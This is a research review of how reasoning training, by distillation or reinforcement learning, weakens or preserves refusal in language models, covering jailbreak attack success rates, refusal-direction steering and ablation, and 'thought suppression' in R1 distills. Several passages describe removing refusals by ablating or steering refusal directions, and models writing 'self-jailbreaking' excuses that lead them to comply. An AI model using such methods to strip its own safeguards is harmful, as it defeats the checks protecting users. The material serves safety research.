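The content of the teacher's responses may matter more than how well they match the student's own. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 1,000 R1 responses that had passed a safety filter, plus 100 harmless examples. (This is not the team that tested the distills in Chinese.) The ASR on plain harmful requests fell from 60% to 20%. Against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt based on the model's replies, it fell only from 66% to 54%.

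Many of R1's responses rejected the harmful core of a request but hesitated over a harmless-looking part of the disguise, such as a persona the user wanted the model to adopt. The filter kept these responses but removed many others, so their share of the data rose from 33% to 66%. With 250 examples per condition, removing the other risky patterns didn't lower the attack success rate, but removing this kind of hesitation as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

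When Zhang and colleagues instructed R1 to refuse immediately and without considering alternatives, training on the resulting data lowered the 7B student's ASR to 4% on plain requests and 12% against PAIR. *RealSafe-R1* also reports improved safety after training the R1 distills on 15,000 R1 responses written under explicit instructions to refuse. Both results weaken the mismatch argument, because R1's students can learn to refuse from its responses when those responses refuse clearly.

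Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the students had little refusal to build on. They trained models to give a fixed refusal after an empty chain of thought. The ASR against PAIR fell from 92% to 2% in Qwen3-14B, which already refused 96% of plain harmful requests. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it only fell from 66% to 64%, and the rate on plain requests stayed at about 60%. However, Qwen3 models can already answer without a chain of thought, so the format may have suited Qwen3-14B better. A similar method that Lee and colleagues tried, with a short fixed chain of thought, reduced R1-Distill-Llama-8B's harmful answers on StrongREJECT to 0.6%, but the model then also refused half of a set of harmless prompts.

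### Students that learned refusal and students that lost it

Qwen3-8B is a distilled model that refuses well. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, it learned to reason from Qwen3-235B-A22B, without reinforcement learning of its own. The larger model had been through both reasoning and general reinforcement learning. Part of the distillation was on-policy, so Qwen3-8B learned partly from text it had written itself. Before any extra safety training, it gave harmful answers to only 4.5% of StrongREJECT prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 54.0% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The R1 distills may therefore refuse poorly because of DeepSeek's data or method rather than distillation in general. Size also matters, since the smaller Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 66.5% of the prompts.

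The clearest evidence against this explanation is s1.1-7B, which lost most of its refusals after distillation. Its parent had safety training and already refused reliably, so the student can't have simply failed to learn refusal. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) likewise found DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distill less safe than its chat-trained parent, Llama 3.3. Even training on data selected for safety can make a model less safe. SafeChain, for example, raised Qwen3-8B's share of harmful answers from 4.5% to 39.0%.

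A lack of good refusal examples could still contribute in both situations. A student made from a base model would have little chance to learn refusal, while one made from a chat model would get no practice refusing to keep it from forgetting how. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same reasoning data, with and without clear refusals, would separate the two effects. If the data without refusals left the base model's refusal rate unchanged but lowered the Instruct model's, the two students could end up equally compliant for these different reasons.

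## Do the parent's refusal directions still work in the reasoning model?

One way to decide between these explanations is to compute a refusal direction in the parent model and test it in the reasoning model. If the parent's refusal mechanism is intact but a stronger tendency to help overrides it, adding the parent's direction should produce refusals, and ablating it should remove the refusals that remain. If training rotated the direction, or the parent never had a refusal mechanism, the parent's direction should have neither effect.

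If the refusal mechanism is weakened, adding the parent's vector may or may not work. It still works if the model produces a smaller signal but later layers respond to it as before, as happened in the toy model when the score fell to 1. It may fail if the later layers respond less.

Some studies only measure the cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions, which shows how closely the directions align. Steering one model with the other's direction tests whether that direction affects refusal in the steered model, and this can give a different result from the cosine.

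### Directions from base models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal directions in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: Meta's base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a Tulu 3 model that Ai2 made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. For each version, the team computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two.

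They then used the directions to steer the later models, and repeated the test with a small Qwen model and Gemma-2-9B. In each test, they used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't". Without intervention, the models refused at most 3% of the harmless requests.

| Direction from | Used in | Harmful requests refused, no intervention | Own direction ablated | Borrowed direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Borrowed direction added |
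|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Tulu 3 | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama base | Llama Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Tulu 3 | Llama Instruct | 98% | 1% | 36% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B base | Qwen1.5-0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B base | Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |

In Llama Instruct and Gemma, the base model's direction had almost no effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that directions from base models have limited use afterwards. Two results fit this conclusion poorly. Adding the base direction made Tulu 3 refuse 85% of harmless requests, which the researchers call abnormal and attribute to a general readiness to refuse. They also count Qwen as a failure, although ablating the base direction lowered its refusals by 72 points, while ablating Qwen's own direction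 lowered them by 81.

Both exceptions could arise because adding a vector depends on its length, while ablating it does not. Suppose that the base model's vector has length L and cosine c with the axis that refusal depends on in the later model. Adding the vector once raises a prompt's refusal score by L × c. Ablating it removes a share c² of the score, provided that the rest of the activation doesn't overlap with the vector. In the toy model, where a harmless prompt scores 0, a harmful one scores 3 and the threshold is 1.5, two different vectors would have these effects:

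| Base model's vector | Harmless prompt after adding it | Harmful prompt after ablating it |
|---|---|---|
| length 10, cosine 0.2 | 2.0, refused | 2.88, refused |
| length 1, cosine 0.95 | 0.95, answered | 0.29, answered |

The long, badly aligned vector behaves like the Llama base direction in Tulu 3, and the short, well-aligned one behaves somewhat like the base direction in Qwen. Du and colleagues don't report the lengths, so this is only one possible explanation. The Tulu 3 ablation result is also uninformative, because the model still refused 79% of harmful requests even after its own direction was ablated.

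In a similar experiment on truthfulness, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three versions of Llama. When a probe trained on the base model classified statements in the later models, its accuracy was within 4 percentage points of that of their own probes. Steering the later models with the base direction also worked about as well as steering them with their own. Directions from a base model can therefore survive post-training, so the failure for refusal can't be explained by post-training changing every direction.

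However, the Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its harmful-minus-harmless direction probably reflects the content of the requests more than any decision to refuse them. This would fit the faint precursor of a refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson found in the OLMo-3 base model.

The token position could explain part of the low cosine similarity in Llama. Du and colleagues chose the most effective position for each model separately: the fourth-last token of the prompt for the base model, the second-last for Tulu 3 and the last for Instruct. But the base direction also failed in Gemma, where both directions came from the last token.

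### What this implies for the R1 distills

Du and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, so applying their results to DeepSeek's distills is an inference. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the same Llama base model. If the base model's refusal direction failed in the distill, that wouldn't by itself show that reasoning training had damaged anything, because the same direction also fails in Llama Instruct, which refuses 98% of harmful requests.

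The direction from Llama Instruct clearly controls refusal in that model, but the distill can't have inherited it from Instruct, because the two models were made separately from the same base. If the direction also worked in the distill, that would show that the two models had developed similar mechanisms, or that the base already responded to the direction.

The Tulu 3 results make the first possibility realistic. Du and colleagues treat Tulu 3 as an intermediate stage before Llama Instruct, but the two models are siblings from different developers. Ablating Tulu 3's refusal direction in Llama Instruct still lowered refusal of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusal of harmless requests to 98%. The second possibility is also realistic. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 forum post by Kissane and colleagues that Du and colleagues cite, found that directions from Instruct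 models also work in base models.

### Learning to refuse through safety reasoning

A new direction doesn't necessarily produce weaker refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning. The second, safety reasoning, added a chain of thought before the answer to judge whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

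The two fine-tuning methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. ORPO needed pairs of responses and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results may partly reflect the difference in data. Nguyen and colleagues describe all three starting models as base models, but they also call Qwen3-8B a reasoning model and switch its thinking mode on and off. Qwen3-8B had therefore probably been through some post-training already.

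All three methods moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's direction and from one another. In every model, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from safety reasoning. In the late layers of Gemma, for example, the cosine similarity between the first two fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

Poor estimation is unlikely to explain these differences. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed each direction from resampled prompts, its cosine with the original was usually above 0.9, though it dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some of Qwen's layers. Another useful control would be to repeat the same training method with a different random seed, because we don't know how much the directions differ between two such runs.

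The strength of the refusal direction also changed. Nguyen and colleagues measured it at each layer by dividing the direction's length by the average length of the activations there. After plain fine-tuning or ORPO, this ratio in Llama and Qwen peaked somewhere between layers 22 and 30 and then declined. After safety reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. The pattern was less clear in Gemma, where the safety-reasoning model had a high ratio in two separate groups of layers.

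The training may also have changed which parts of the network compute refusal. Nguyen and colleagues copied the activation of one component at a time from a harmless prompt into a harmful one and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after plain fine-tuning, while the feed-forward network in the last layer had the largest effect after safety reasoning. In Qwen, feed-forward networks had the largest effects with all three methods.

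Some of the difference in direction could come from the format of the response. A model with plain fine-tuning begins a refusal after a harmful prompt and an answer after a harmless one, so the two averages differ partly because the responses begin differently. After safety reasoning training, Gemma and Qwen began both kinds of response with a chain of thought, which would remove that part of the difference. But in the published examples, the Llama model refused plain harmful requests without a chain of thought first, and its direction was also distinct.

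The table shows how the models behaved. A lower figure is better in every column.

| Model and training | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, plain fine-tuning | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, safety reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, before training | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
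| Gemma, plain fine-tuning | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, safety reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, before training | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, safety reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Safety reasoning produced the most distinctive refusal direction, yet it protected Llama much better than plain fine-tuning, scoring 6.7% on StrongREJECT against 34.3% (lower is safer). It also caused almost no unnecessary refusals in Gemma. A low cosine similarity between the refusal directions of a parent and a reasoning model is therefore not evidence of lost refusal unless the behaviour has changed too.

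The advantage over plain fine-tuning is narrower than the Llama scores suggest. Only one seventh of the StrongREJECT prompts were direct requests, and the rest used disguises or encodings. Role-play prompts got harmful answers from the plainly fine-tuned Llama 65% of the time. On WildJailbreak, the difference between the two methods in Llama was small enough to be due to chance.

The chains of thought in this experiment were about safety, so they gave the models practice at recognising harm and then refusing, which maths solutions don't. The results show that reasoning training can change the direction while strengthening refusal, but they don't show what maths training does to the direction. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the models' directions only geometrically, without inserting one model's direction into another.

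### Steering reasoning models

Yong and Bach restored refusals in s1.1-7B by steering it with refusal directions from its Qwen parent, which is the best evidence that a parent's directions can still work after reasoning training.

In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar got the opposite result with a direction for cognitive bias rather than refusal. They wrote 470 questions in eleven categories, each with a tempting wrong answer suggested by a common bias, such as ignoring how rare something is. They trained a probe on activations recorded before the response and added the probe's direction during generation.

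With steering on the three most vulnerable categories, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the tempting answer 31% of the time at one end of the range and 69% at the other. The same procedure had no consistent effect on R1-Distill-Llama-8B at any of four layers, and at layer 31 the rate varied by only 5 percentage points. Biased and unbiased cases were still distinguishable in the distilled model's activations.

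The procedure included the layer where the probe on the distill worked best, so Liu and Sreedhar may have computed a new direction in the distill instead of inserting Llama's. If so, the result would be less about transfer between models than about a direction that a probe can detect but that doesn't control the answer.

In the same study, the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 gave tempting answers at a rate of 19.6% for Instruct and 0.4% for Think. This difference in behaviour does not show that a direction failed to transfer.

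The two steering results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differed in many ways. Yong and Bach used a true parent, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is only a sibling of the R1 distill. The distill also had far more training than s1.1-7B. Its dataset was 800 times as large, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports two to three epochs of training on it.

The steering methods also differed. Liu and Sreedhar added a fixed vector continuously, while Yong and Bach intervened just after an excuse and varied the strength. A vector of a given length may have less effect in a model with larger activations, and Liu and Sreedhar don't rule out that a calibrated intervention would work. The topic may matter too, since a model can recalculate the answer to a probability question during a long chain of thought and so undo an early push towards the wrong answer.

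*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) suggests that directions often carry over between closely related models, though it doesn't study refusal. It trained vectors to improve reasoning when added to a model's activations, rather than computing them by subtracting averages. In several model families, these vectors kept part of their benefit when inserted into a closely related model. Vectors trained at different layers also gave similar improvements, even though an early vector's effect on the activations became nearly perpendicular to the later vectors as it passed through the network. This is another case in which directions with a low cosine similarity have similar effects on behaviour.

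### Refusing by skipping the chain of thought

A reasoning model can also acquire a way of refusing that its parent could not have had. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) first computed a "refusal–compliance" vector in each of eight chat models, weighting each prompt by how likely the model was to refuse it. Steering towards compliance lowered the average probability of refusal on JailbreakBench from 0.91 to 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.92 to 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. They report these results only for the chat models, not for the R1 distills.

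Cyberey and Evans tested three R1 distills on 513 harmful requests and 1,455 politically sensitive ones, on topics the Chinese government would probably object to. The distills often ended the chain of thought as soon as it began, which they call "thought suppression".

| R1 distill | Type of request | Refused | Skipped thinking | Refused and skipped thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
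| Qwen-1.5B | sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen-7B | harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen-7B | sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-32B | harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen-32B | sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

All three distills refused sensitive requests more often than harmful ones. At least 95% of the refusals of sensitive requests came without any thinking, while 81% to 90% of the refusals of harmful requests came after a chain of thought. The distills therefore seem to reach refusals in two ways. A third or more of the responses to sensitive requests skipped the thinking but contained no refusal phrase, and many of these repeated official positions.

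Cyberey and Evans computed a direction for thought suppression in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by comparing the model's probability of ending its chain of thought immediately with its probability of continuing. Steering along this direction changed both probabilities as expected. In a few published examples, steering against it also led to fuller answers on political subjects. They don't report how much steering changed the refusal rate across the full set of prompts.

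The parent of this distill, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a base model that DeepSeek had not yet trained to write its chain of thought between markers, so the habit of skipping the chain of thought on sensitive topics almost certainly came from DeepSeek's distillation data. Distillation can therefore pass on at least one kind of refusal, which these students use often. Testing only the parent's directions could miss a way of refusing that training added.

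### Features that distillation adds

A *crosscoder* can search for new features without starting from a known direction. It is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it represents the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each model. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on R1-Distill-Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their base models.

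To find what distillation had added, they compared the sizes of each feature's two vectors:

ratio = size in the distill / size in the base model

score = ratio / (1 + ratio)

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models. A score near 1 means it is specific to the distill, and a score near 0 means it is specific to the base model. Most features scored close to 0.5. The average score was higher for the 14B model, which suggests that larger distills may gain more features of their own.

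The features specific to the distilled models included one for self-reflection, often active around the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. When Baek and Tegmark ablated reasoning features like these, the distilled models became less likely to produce the corresponding words, while the base models hardly changed. Steering with a single feature could make a distilled model check a simple sum repeatedly or reach its conclusion faster.

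None of the new features Baek and Tegmark describe concerns safety or refusal, but their method was unlikely to find one. Half of the training text was R1's reasoning about maths, science and code, and the other half was general web text. A feature for refusing harmful requests would rarely be active in either. They also labelled only the 100 features at each end of the ranking and examined one layer halfway through each model.

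The score would also miss some of the changes that matter for refusal. It would fall to 0.25 if a refusal feature shrank to a third of its original size, but it could stay near 0.5 if the feature rotated without changing size, and the feature would then count as shared. Comparing the two vectors' directions as well as their sizes would reveal the rotation. Training the crosscoder on a mixture of harmful and harmless chat requests would give it a better chance of finding refusal features.

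### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compute refusal or harmfulness directions in both a chat-trained parent and its reasoning model, then test each direction in the other model. Yong and Bach come closest for steering, but they took their directions only from the parent.

Zhu and colleagues also used the reasoning models' true parents. Their safety-direction penalty suggests that the parent's direction matters during training, but doesn't show whether adding that direction to the finished model would restore refusal.

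Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B would be a good first pair to test because the drop in refusal between them is large. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-70B would test the effect of DeepSeek's own data. DeepSeek used its lowest initial learning rate for the 70B distill, 0.00002 compared with 0.00005 for the 8B Llama distill, so the 70B model may have changed less internally.

The experimenters would compute a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in both models, using the same prompts, layers and token positions. To interpret the cosines between the two models' directions, they would need to estimate an upper limit by recomputing each direction on resampled prompts, and a chance level by using unrelated directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that the chance level can be high at the end of the chat template.

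The experimenters would then steer each model with its own direction, the other model's direction and random vectors. All the vectors should have the same length, so that a short vector's weak effect isn't mistaken for a sign that it points in the wrong direction. They would add the vectors on harmless requests and ablate them on requests the reasoning model still refuses.

Researchers should also intervene separately on the prompt, the chain of thought and the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues found that refusal scores dropped sharply at those last tokens. The reasoning model's own refusal direction is a necessary control. It should be possible to find one, since Yamaguchi and colleagues reduced refusal in all four of their reasoning models by ablating such directions.

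| Parent's refusal direction in the reasoning model | Reasoning model's own direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | similar direction and length | refusal is intact, but something overrides it |
| works | similar direction, much shorter | the signal has weakened |
| works | different direction, also works | refusal has more than one path |
| fails | different direction, works | the mechanism has rotated, or training has built a new one |
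| fails | fails everywhere | the mechanism is lost, or a single direction doesn't capture it |

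## Does reinforcement learning change refusal less than distillation?

Most of the evidence for lost refusal comes from models that learned to reason by imitating another model, such as s1.1-7B and the R1 distills. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) might weaken refusal less, because it trains a model only on text the model itself has written. The available tests mostly support this, but the RLVR models in those tests either improved much less at reasoning than the distilled ones or started from parent models that did not refuse reliably.

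### Imitation and reweighting

Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind reasoning distillation, maximises

Σ_t log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

averaged over the training examples. Here x is a problem, y* is the teacher's solution, and π gives the student's probability for each token of that solution after the tokens before it. RLVR maximises the verifier's score minus a penalty for drift, v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), averaged over the student's own answers. The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is

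KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are the same, and large when p often produces answers that are rare under q. If p gives two answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, and q gives them 1% and 99%, KL(p ‖ q) is 3.8 and KL(q ‖ p) is 2.2.

Maximising the first objective amounts to minimising KL(teacher ‖ student). The student has to raise the probability of whatever the teacher wrote, even if it would almost never have written that itself. RLVR can only strengthen answers that the student already produces, and its best possible result is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

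π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(v(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers that earn the same reward keep the same relative probabilities.

Suppose that a parent model answers maths problems briefly 99% of the time and with a long chain of thought 1% of the time. On harmful requests, it starts a chain of thought only 0.1% of the time. For simplicity, assume that it helps with a harmful request whenever it starts a chain of thought and refuses otherwise. Suppose also that a single number in the network, shared by all prompts, controls how readily the model starts a chain of thought. If p is the probability that it starts one, training on maths adds the same amount to the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], on harmful requests as on maths problems, even though no training example contained a harmful request.

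| Training on maths | Long answers to maths problems | KL from the parent on maths | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the parent) | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| imitating a teacher's long solutions | 90% | 3.8 | 47% |
| RLVR, long and brief answers equally accurate | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| RLVR, long answers right 90% of the time and brief ones 50%, β = 0.1 | 36% | 1.0 | 5% |
| the same with β = 0.05 | 97% | 4.3 | 75% |

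Imitation trains the model to give long answers whether or not they help, and this weakens refusal. RLVR doesn't favour long answers when brief ones are just as accurate, so behaviour on harmful requests stays the same. When long answers are more accurate, RLVR also makes them more common, and with a weak enough penalty it damages refusal more than imitation does. In this example, RLVR's advantage depends on changing the model only a little, and it disappears once RLVR teaches the model to reason at length as often as imitation does.

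*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting in language models and robotic models similarly depended on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, so KL accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning that reached similar performance on the new task.

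*On-policy* data, meaning samples from the model being trained, may matter more than the explicit KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to such data and suggests that samples refreshed once per epoch would be close enough. If so, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers should share much of the benefit. Lee and colleagues used self-generated safety data of this kind. On Qwen3-0.6B, their method gave better safety than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and similar reasoning, in about a seventh of the time. Whether the training text comes from the model itself may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

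### A theorem about safety under RLVR

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without weakening safety. Their theorem treats a response as a choice among a finite set of "token paths". Each path r has a fixed chance g(r) of succeeding at the task and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. The optimal RLVR model reweights the paths by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and its average safety changes by

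Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both quantities computed over the reference model's paths. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Without that assumption, the change is at most √χ², where χ² is another measure of the distance between the two distributions.

That limit is often too loose to be useful. For example, if the probability of one of two paths rises from 10% to 50%, √χ² is 1.33, but a safety rate can't change by more than 1.

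A bigger problem is that the theorem treats each prompt separately. If the verifier gives every answer to a harmful request a reward of zero, the model's behaviour on that request doesn't change under the formula. Real training can still change it, because all prompts share the same weights, as in the toy example. A model that could adjust its answers to each prompt independently would also keep its refusals after distillation on maths solutions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why, on prompts outside the training data, RLVR should be safer than distillation.

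The KL penalty is also unlikely to explain the experimental results. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for their 32B model. Even at the higher value, the optimal model's odds of taking a path that always succeeds over one that always fails would be e^1000 times its parent's. They also stopped training early, which may have done more to keep the models close to their parents.

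### Safety benchmarks after RLVR

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, with their parent models. The 1,418 prompts came from five sets covering hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful requests. One classifier labeled each answer as harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 to 4. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The average score hardly changed after RLVR (−0.02) and rose by 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning.

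Weighting the published rates for each model by the number of prompts reproduces both averages for harmful answers, and shows where they come from.

| Model | Training | Parent | Harmful answers, before → after | AIME 2024, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | RLVR, maths | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.0% → 28.6% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Math-7B | RLVR, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 59.8% → 51.0% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
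| Cho and colleagues' REINFORCE++ 7B | RLVR, maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 59.8% → 39.4% | 8.6% → 20.0% |
| CodeR1 7B | RLVR, code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% → 15.2% | not reported |
| Cho and colleagues' RLVR 7B | RLVR, maths | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5% → 16.9% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Cho and colleagues' RLVR 32B | RLVR, maths | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% → 13.8% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | supervised | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% → 25.0% | 13.3% → 60.0% |
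| s1.1-32B | supervised | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8% → 44.1% | 13.3% → 53.3% |

(The paper's reasoning results list the REINFORCE++ model under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead.)

The average improvement after RLVR comes entirely from two models whose parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was an untuned base model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. In the other four models, harmful answers became slightly more common. The increase in the 32B model is probably real, because its rate of harmful answers on the largest set (1,000 prompts) rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, nearly four standard errors. So RLVR seems to have made this chat-trained parent somewhat less safe, although the two supervised models from the same parent became much less safe.

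The comparison at 32B is the most useful because all three models share a chat-trained parent, but the RLVR model improved much less than the supervised ones. It gained about 3 points on AIME 2024, or one problem out of 30, while the supervised models gained 40 to 47 points. Cho and colleagues don't report whether their RLVR models began to write longer chains of thought. If they didn't, they may have kept refusing for the same reason as the 14B model that Zhu and colleagues trained, which never learned to think before answering.

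Still, models that gain more in reasoning don't always lose more safety. OpenThinker-32B did better than s1.1-32B on AIME and gave far fewer harmful answers. Other developers trained both models, using different data, so the gap between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR could also partly reflect the particular datasets.

Cho and colleagues used plain labels for the user and assistant instead of the models' own chat markers, and added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Their results may not carry over to ordinary use, because Zhao and colleagues found that chat models refuse less when the template tokens are missing. Cho and colleagues also measured only outputs, so their results don't show whether RLVR preserved the parent models' refusal directions.

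### Internal drift after maths training

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more evenly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 maths problems with each method. For supervised fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, with or without a chain of thought, and the researchers kept those with the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the 14B model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for correct answers.

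They measured internal change with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They averaged the activations' coordinates along the first two of these directions across layers, then calculated the distance between the parent's average and the trained model's. The table gives this "PCA shift" for three kinds of task, along with two benchmark scores.

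| Measure | Parent | Supervised, no chain of thought | Supervised, chain of thought | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 69.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| PCA shift, maths | – | 21.4 | 19.2 | 8.5 |
| PCA shift, other reasoning | – | 10.9 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| PCA shift, non-reasoning | – | 113.7 | 38.2 | 36.9 |

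The reinforcement-learning model became as good at competition maths as the model fine-tuned on chains of thought, but only the reinforcement-learning model kept its ability to follow instructions. This is better evidence than the 32B comparison that RLVR can teach reasoning with fewer side effects. The KL penalty can't be the reason, because Huan and colleagues switched it off. However, their learning rate was 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the supervised model's extra drift.

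Reinforcement learning also changed output probabilities less than supervised fine-tuning did. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the parent model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised fine-tuning without chains of thought. In one example, a request for a resignation email, 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's response had changed rank from the parent's predictions, compared with 158 in the supervised model's response, including "Hmm" and many instances of "Wait". Words typical of maths answers had spread to an unrelated request, much as long answers did in the toy example.

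Huan and colleagues tested maths, science, coding, planning, conversation, instruction following and the detection of false statements, but not harmful requests. They also started from a base model, which hadn't been trained to refuse, so their experiment couldn't have shown trained refusals being lost.

The PCA results don't allow a firm inference about refusal either. Harmful requests probably have most in common with the non-reasoning tasks, where the shift after reinforcement learning (36.9) was almost as large as after supervised fine-tuning with chains of thought (38.2). A refusal direction could also rotate without affecting the two directions that vary most. s1.1-32B had a non-reasoning shift of only 7.5, yet its harmful answers rose from 9.8% to 44.1%. Comparing PCA distances between models is risky because they depend on the scale of each model's activations, but a small shift doesn't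 guarantee that refusal is preserved.

### Parents of the models trained "only" by reinforcement learning

Yong and Bach most directly challenge the idea that RLVR leaves refusal intact. UniReason and Nemotron, the two models they class as trained only by reinforcement learning, answered most harmful requests, and their reasoning sometimes led them to comply instead of refusing.

Huan and colleagues made UniReason by training Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning, which settles the earlier uncertainty about its parent model. Because they didn't start from the chat-trained Qwen3-14B, UniReason's high attack success rate shows that maths training with RLVR didn't give a base model reliable refusal. Finding out whether RLVR made the model more compliant would require testing Qwen3-14B-Base on the same requests.

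Nemotron can't show that RLVR removed refusals either. Nvidia started from an R1 distill, which may already have been just as compliant.

UniReason wrote the kind of excuses seen in self-jailbreaking even though its reinforcement learning used no teacher's chains of thought. A model therefore doesn't need to imitate a teacher's reasoning to write them. This fits the earlier suggestion that these excuses come from pretraining.

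Kini and colleagues offer some evidence that reinforcement learning also weakens restraint, though they measured toxicity rather than refusal. With a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 17.7% for chat models, 31.4% for models trained by reinforcement learning and 41.9% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. When the system prompt prohibited toxic content, the averages were 13.5%, 20.9% and 40.9%. Reinforcement learning did worst on stereotyping among the training methods they compared.

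These averages fit the view that reinforcement learning damages some restraints less than distillation does but isn't harmless. But they measure the effect of reinforcement learning only if those models were trained directly from the chat models they are compared with. The paper's "matched" baselines don't guarantee this, as the R1 distills showed. Its headline safety score also excludes the reinforcement-learning models.

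### GPT-OSS-20B and deliberative alignment

GPT-OSS-20B refused far more often than the R1 distills in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests. This may not show that reinforcement learning by itself protects refusal, because OpenAI also gave the model safety training called *deliberative alignment*, which combined examples of reasoning about written safety policies with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe responses.

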